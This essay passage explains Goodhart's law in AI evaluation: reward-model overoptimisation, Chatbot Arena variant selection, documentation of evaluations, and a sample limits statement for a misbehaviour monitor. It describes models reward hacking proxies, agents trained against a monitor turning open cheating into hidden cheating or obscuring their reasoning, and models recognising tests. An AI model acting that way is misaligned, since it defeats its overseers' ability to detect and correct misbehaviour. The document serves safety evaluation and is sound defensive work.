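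They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. The researchers recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimisation increased.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

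Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines how quickly true quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly it later declines. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

For best-of-n selection, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers would give only three quarters of the improvement in true quality found at the peak. Their proxy scores would be higher, though, so a developer who saw only those scores would think the extra search was worthwhile.

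Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in quality, because with such noise true quality would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the extremal form of Goodhart's law was mainly responsible.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true quality. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true quality didn't start to fall sooner, although the experiment covered only two sizes. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour worked no better than stopping the training early.

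An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is also a reward model, so it and the proxies may share faults that people wouldn't have. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and what they actually want. The language models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advise caution about extending the curves to more capable models.

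### What later work changed

Some newer training methods learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model whose score they could exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve still fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

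Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement in true quality grows roughly as:

√(min{ln M, K})

The smaller of K and ln M limits the improvement. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes, because the data contain too little information to guide it. In best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth choosing from grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Adding data also brings diminishing returns. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

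Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the preference labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96% when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a rule based on ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments again used a model in place of people, and they reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model.

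### Training against a monitor

A monitor can also become an optimisation target. Suppose the example monitor's 80% sensitivity is an average over two kinds of misbehaviour. Of 10,000 transcripts, 200 are bad: 160 involve open cheating and 40 involve hidden cheating. The monitor catches 95% of the open cheating and 20% of the hidden cheating. Now suppose the developer penalises the agent for every flag, and half of the open cheating stops while the other half becomes hidden.

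| Per 10,000 transcripts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 160 | 0 |
| Hidden cheating | 40 | 120 |
| Sensitivity of the monitor | 80% | 20% |
| Total flags | 356 | 222 |
| Bad transcripts estimated with the old error rates | 200 | 28 |

Misbehaviour has fallen by 40%, but the developer thinks it has fallen by 86% because they still assume the monitor's sensitivity is 80%. The monitor now misses 96 bad transcripts, up from 40.

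OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor can teach the model to leave out its bad intentions while it continues to misbehave. Both the monitor and any person who reads the reasoning then have less evidence of the misbehavior.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, though they can still score its answers and actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI already had a policy against grading the reasoning directly, but it discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring, and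 mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So exposing the reasoning to graders doesn't always damage monitoring, and whether it does may depend on how strongly the reward favours misleading reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained on a faulty reward often cheated without the monitor detecting it. In some runs, this was because their reasoning had shrunk to a few uninformative words.

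### Selecting the best score on Chatbot Arena

People can overoptimise a metric without training a model on it. Chatbot Arena scores AI models using visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the score of the one they released. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

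If N equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of σ, the best score will be too high by about 0.6σ on average when N is 2, 1.5σ when N is 10, and 2σ when N is 27. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A company that submits many weaker models can outrank a stronger competitor that submits only one.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

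LMArena, the arena's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the identical entries overlap. They do, and if the reported margins are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences.

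A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested gains of 50 points or more from testing many variants, but LMArena pointed out that the result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would imply a standard error of about 5 points per score if the variants were equally good. With a standard error of 11 points, about what the identical entries had, the same calculation gives a gain of 25 points. Much of the disagreement about chance gains is therefore about how many votes each variant receives before the company chooses.

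LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after the release. This is true for the part of the advantage that came from luck. But if the arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave about 60% of the original bias, while a score from the new votes alone would have none.

New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to the arena's visitors. LMArena considers such gains genuine, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. They are genuine if the score is meant to measure appeal to these visitors, but perhaps not if it is meant to measure general ability. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

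Some evidence supports this concern. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show how human votes would change, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

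LMArena still allows companies to test several variants. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena treats the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes.

### Metrics that survive optimisation

Goodhart's law is a tendency with exceptions. For years, developers have trained language models to predict text, and prediction loss on held-out text, the basis of Pachocki's proposed limit, still measures how well a model predicts. ImageNet also remained a good way to rank models, despite years of research aimed at the same test set.

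Prediction loss is hard to game because of its formula. If q is the true probability of each possible next word and p is the model's estimate, the expected loss is:

−Σ q ln p = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the inherent unpredictability of the text, which the model can't change. The second is zero only when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that assigns these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for one that assigns 50/50 and 0.93 for an overconfident one that assigns 95/5.

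The correct answer also comes from the text itself, so there is no grader to persuade. But a program's score is a safe target only if the program checks everything that matters. SWE-bench is also scored by a program, and its tests are incomplete, so models can pass them with bad fixes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a more general condition in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation no longer helps the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between metric and goal. Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the tail is long, so that very large errors are rare but still common enough for a search to find them. The grader with the odd phrase has an error of this kind. A thousand small, independent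 errors would be much less dangerous, even if they made the grader less accurate on an average answer.

The surviving metrics also support only narrow claims, about how well a model predicts text or which of two models classifies images better.

### Practical safeguards

The most direct safeguard is a held-out metric, one that nobody uses to train or select the model. A developer might train on an AI grader's scores and periodically have people judge a few hundred answers. If the grader's score keeps rising while the human score falls, the developer should stop training. Held-out data is also the usual way to detect ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of Goodhart's law where the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples.

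A held-out metric also becomes a target if the developer checks it after every change and keeps the version that scores best. If each score has a standard error of σ, the best score among three equally good versions is on average about 0.8σ too high, and the best among 1,000 is about 3.2σ too high. Limiting the number of checks reduces this bias, but the bias grows so slowly with each check that only a strict limit makes a large difference. Singh and colleagues recommend that each company test at most about three variants at once on Chatbot Arena and that the site publish every result. A developer can also set aside a second group of questions and use it only once, after choosing the final model.

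Collecting new human labels during training corrects the proxy where the model has begun to exploit it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final true score. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. Retraining the reward model reduces the extremal error but leaves the regressional error unchanged.

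Developers can also limit the optimisation itself by stopping early or setting a KL budget that matches the amount of preference data. Or they can combine several reward models and lower the score when the models disagree. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier research found that such methods can reduce overoptimisation. However, combining reward models doesn't help detect a mistake that they all share.

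A developer can use one monitor in training and keep a second, which looks at different evidence, for measurement only. The developer needs to retest the second monitor's sensitivity after training, with planted cases that include the kinds of misbehaviour the first monitor tends to miss. During training and again before deployment, OpenAI evaluates how easy its models are to monitor. A developer that repeats a training run until the second monitor raises few flags is still selecting on that monitor. A record of every run and check would let an outside reviewer see how much selection had taken place.

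## How developers and evaluators state the limits on use

A monitor intended only for measurement stays useful as long as nobody trains or selects a model on it. Engineers who train later models may not know this, so the monitor's builders have to write down what it is for and what would make its results unreliable.

If the builders of the example monitor write only that it "may produce false positives", a reader can't tell whether one flag in ten is wrong or nearly all of them. If they add that it wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, a reader who knows the base rate can estimate how many flags are false alarms. Many readers won't do that calculation, so the builders should also say that, as a result, nobody should suspend an agent because of a single flag.

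### From model cards to evaluation cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with their models. A card describes the model, the data used to train and test it, and how well it works for different groups of people. It also lists the uses the developer intended and the uses the developer considers out of scope. These exclusions apply only to uses of the model, so a developer can rule out medical advice without explaining what a score of 90% on a medical exam is evidence of.

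Later formats describe the test as well as the model. BenchmarkCards, for example, record how a benchmark was built, how it scores answers and what its limitations are. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine such records with details of each test run and model. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a report should contain, and interviewed 12 engineers, evaluators and policy staff.

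An evaluation card covers whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score is comparable with others. The card also gives non-specialists a summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The summary has no field for unsuitable uses, so it is less explicit about them than a model card.

Reuel and colleagues also used their system to audit about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators'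 records contained 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' contained none.

The median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields that the cards ask for (10.7%). This probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because the system found a matching benchmark card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore likely has no card, and some of the missing information may exist in papers that the system didn't process.

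Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one organisation. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% limit. That limit does not account for random error, which alone can produce such a difference on a benchmark of 100 questions. Still, readers of a published score usually have no second score to compare it with.

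Benchmark papers have a similar gap. A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a paper gives the number of questions, readers can calculate the standard error themselves, but they can't tell how much error comes from the grader or the test setup.

### What current guidance asks for

Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover how to design, run and report safety evaluations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic advises developers to start with a clearly defined question and decide whether the test is observational or causal. An observational test might measure how often a model gives poor advice in conversations with distressed users. A causal test might compare conversations with and without a new safeguard to see whether it changes that rate. Anthropic also wants specialists such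 as psychologists and biologists to help decide what counts as harm.

Small choices in running a test can change its result. Ryan's examples are using multiple-choice instead of open questions and reordering the options. Anthropic therefore asks developers to document the setup well enough for others to repeat the test. Its three priorities are to define what to measure before testing, to check AI graders against human judgement and to report uncertainty. Graders can do poorly on such checks. In August, for example, Anthropic introduced a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in only 60% of cases.

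Governments have published similar advice through an international network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the minimum that an evaluator should report:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the contexts of use it applies to
- what the evaluator measured and how
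- the version and settings of the model
- caveats, including the statistical uncertainty
- possible conflicts of interest

Whether an evaluation result is reassuring can depend on who uses the model and how. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. Someone who asks once has a 1% chance of getting an answer, but an attacker who rewords the request 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent.

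Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% may not mean it is better. However, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. With 1,000 questions each, the intervals for 83% and 87% would still overlap slightly, but the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors.

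*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on tests scored by a program or an AI model. It says evaluators should compare the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also consider whether to automate the scoring, because automation favours what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator wants to know. When comparing models, they should score all of them in the same way, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

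The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the guide recommends that evaluators document how they will use the results and whether a benchmark measures the intended ability directly or only by proxy. The guide also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and advises against generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

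Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should say whether a result supports using an agent with or without human review. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help someone who checks its work, but not to work alone. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. This makes it more important to state the limits, because an insurer is much less likely than an engineer to notice one that has been left out.

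NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes problems with monitoring that it leaves for others to solve. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and one said the uncertainty of monitoring results is "in fact, ignored". Another found it unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. Monitoring also depends heavily on the use case, which makes general standards hard to write.

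### Why few evaluators name unsupported uses

These documents agree that an evaluator should report a test's purpose, method and uncertainty. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, adds that evaluators should try several wordings of each prompt and test whole systems as well as the models inside them. It also suggests publishing some test questions and keeping others secret, so that outside experts can judge the test without all of it ending up in training data.

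But neither the Canadian advice nor the Forum's brief recommends that evaluators name decisions that a score must not determine. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to interpret results. NIST advises evaluators not to generalise too far in their claims, but a reader who has only the score may not know which conclusions go too far.

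Evaluators may leave out these limits partly because they can't foresee every use of a score. A list of forbidden decisions could also suggest that everything else is allowed. But most decisions depend on one of a few uses, such as following a trend, comparing models or acting on a single alert. Evaluators can say which of these uses they have evidence to support and mark the rest as untested.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for not stating a test's limits. Evaluators need to withhold some details, such as successful attack methods or test questions about making weapons, but they can usually say that a test doesn't support a release decision without revealing them.

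Commercial interests may matter more, since a developer that names an unsupported use makes its own decisions easier to criticise. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In September, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But NPR reports that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess.

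### Caveats in system cards and risk reports

Developers publish many of their caveats in system cards, which describe a model and its tests, and in risk reports, where they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. In some caveats, they name an error without giving its size. For example, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

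Redwood Research argues that a good result in an alignment assessment is evidence of safety only if the assessment reliably detects misaligned models. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it detects 80% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it detects only 20%, perhaps because most such models recognise the test, the chance is still about 8%. Anthropic's caveat gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The company says it intends to keep separate lines of argument for safety, which makes it less dependent on these tests.

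Other caveats describe the size of an error in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section titled "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". This conveys Anthropic's judgement, but readers can't use it to adjust a score or set a guard band.

A correction in the system card for the same model is much more useful. Anthropic had reported that a multi-agent setup scored 86.81% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A better check then flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the overall score fell to 86.57%.

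The 0.24-point correction corresponds to 3 answers out of about 1,250. A score like this on that many questions has a standard error of about 1 point, so the leaks Anthropic found hardly affect comparisons with other models. The correction doesn't cover any leaks the check missed. Anthropic also notes that, of the single-agent setups, it re-verified only the best-scoring one.

An accurate number can still give readers the wrong impression, as "by less than a factor of 2" did in Anthropic's August risk report. Readers would have learned much more from the estimate itself, with an interval, than from the upper limit.

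METR provides clearer examples of caveats that restrict a use. It warned that none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, so no single one should be quoted as the model's ability. METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that its time horizons informed its impressions of the models but weren't collected specifically for that review, so they are background evidence and not a test of Anthropic's conclusion.

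OpenAI told developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after introducing it, when many people had already relied on the scores. If OpenAI had said earlier which uses the evidence supported, and set a date for the next check, those people might have given the scores less weight.

### Whether readers follow the caveats

METR's time-horizon chart is a good test of whether caveats work, because METR explains the chart's limits in detail and many people outside AI research have seen it. According to The Indian Express, investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies have competed for higher time horizons. Optimists have used it to argue that machines with general human ability are close, while people who worry about AI have used it to warn of an approaching catastrophe.

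An article in MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The chart's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and it doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely AI is to escape human control. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says she isn't sure how long the trend will continue.

Even careful accounts of the chart can contain mistakes. The Indian Express article warns readers against several misreadings, but it says the chart shows the length of tasks an agent can complete "reliably", when METR's main figure is for 50% success. It also presents the chart as showing how long an agent can work before it gets stuck, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

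Some sceptics have also read too much into METR's work, taking its trial of AI coding tools as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. The trial found that developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster.

Many people misread METR's results despite its caveats, but the caveats may still have had some effect. Readers who drew modest conclusions had less reason to write about them, and nobody knows how people would have read the chart without the caveats. Some investors may also have understood the chart's limits and used it anyway because they had nothing better.

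To measure the effect directly, researchers could randomly show people the chart alone, with a general warning, or with a specific statement such as "This doesn't show when AI could replace programmers", and then ask everyone which conclusions the chart supports. If the specific statement worked best, evaluators would have a good reason to name unsupported uses.

Evaluators can put the most important limits on the chart itself, because people often share charts without the surrounding text. For example, METR could write "50% success" in large letters on the vertical axis and shade the area above 16 hours, where it considers its measurements unreliable.

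### A statement for the example monitor

A statement for the example monitor could fit on one page. Suppose the developer has tested it on 500 bad transcripts and 10,000 harmless ones, all labelled by people. The developer could then write:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find transcripts in which an AI agent may have acted improperly |
| Measured errors | Flags 80% of bad transcripts (95% interval 76 to 83%) and 2% of harmless ones (1.7 to 2.3%) |
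| Known artefact | Flags 95% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating; the 80% assumes that four in five bad transcripts involve open cheating |
| Supported uses | Choosing which transcripts people read; estimating a misbehaviour rate of around 2% to within about 1 point, with 500 new random human labels; telling whether misbehaviour has risen or fallen, if the flag rate has changed by more than 1 point and the quarterly checks find no drift |
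| Unsupported uses | Suspending an agent because of one flag; treating an unflagged transcript as proof of good behaviour; estimating rates below 0.5% from the flag rate; comparing two agents without separate human labels for each; screening every action separately; training or selecting models |
| After a flag | A person reads the transcript before anyone takes disruptive action |
| Void if | The developer changes the monitor or its instructions, starts using a new generation of agents, trains an agent against the monitor, or changes how much of the agents' reasoning the monitor can read |
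| Last check | 2 November 2026, by the developer's own staff; valid until 2 February 2027 |

The limits depend on the monitor's error rates and on how precisely the developer knows them. If the false positive rate is estimated at 2% but could be about 0.3 percentage points higher or lower, that uncertainty alone could move a corrected misbehaviour rate by about 0.35 points, so an estimate of 0.3% might really be zero.

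The limit on trends comes from the quarterly check. If people label 2,000 harmless transcripts each quarter, a change of less than about 0.9 points in the false positive rate could go unnoticed. The developer therefore couldn't use the flag rate to show that misbehaviour had fallen from 2% to 1%, because that drop would lower the flag rate by only 0.78 points. With 10,000 labelled transcripts each quarter, the check would detect a change of about 0.4 points, and the statement could support that conclusion.

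The conditions that void the statement are as important as its expiry date, because a new generation of agents could hide more of its cheating the week after a check, making the 80% wrong before the statement expires. The developer would then have to retest the monitor on the new agents before using it for any supported purpose except choosing which transcripts to read. For that use, a temporary loss of accuracy mainly wastes reviewers' time, as long as nobody treats the unflagged transcripts as safe.

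Publishing the whole statement could help someone evade the monitor, since it reveals that the monitor misses most hidden cheating. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the system's developer. A public version could leave out the separate results for open and hidden cheating but keep the list of unsupported uses. An outside auditor should see those results, because the 80% figure alone makes the monitor look better than it is at finding the most worrying cases.

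The developer can also enforce some of the limits in software, so that they apply even to people who never read the statement. The developer can let the monitor send flags to a review queue but not suspend agents, and can block the training system from reading the monitor's scores. When the statement expires, the dashboard can hide the flag rate until someone rechecks the monitor.
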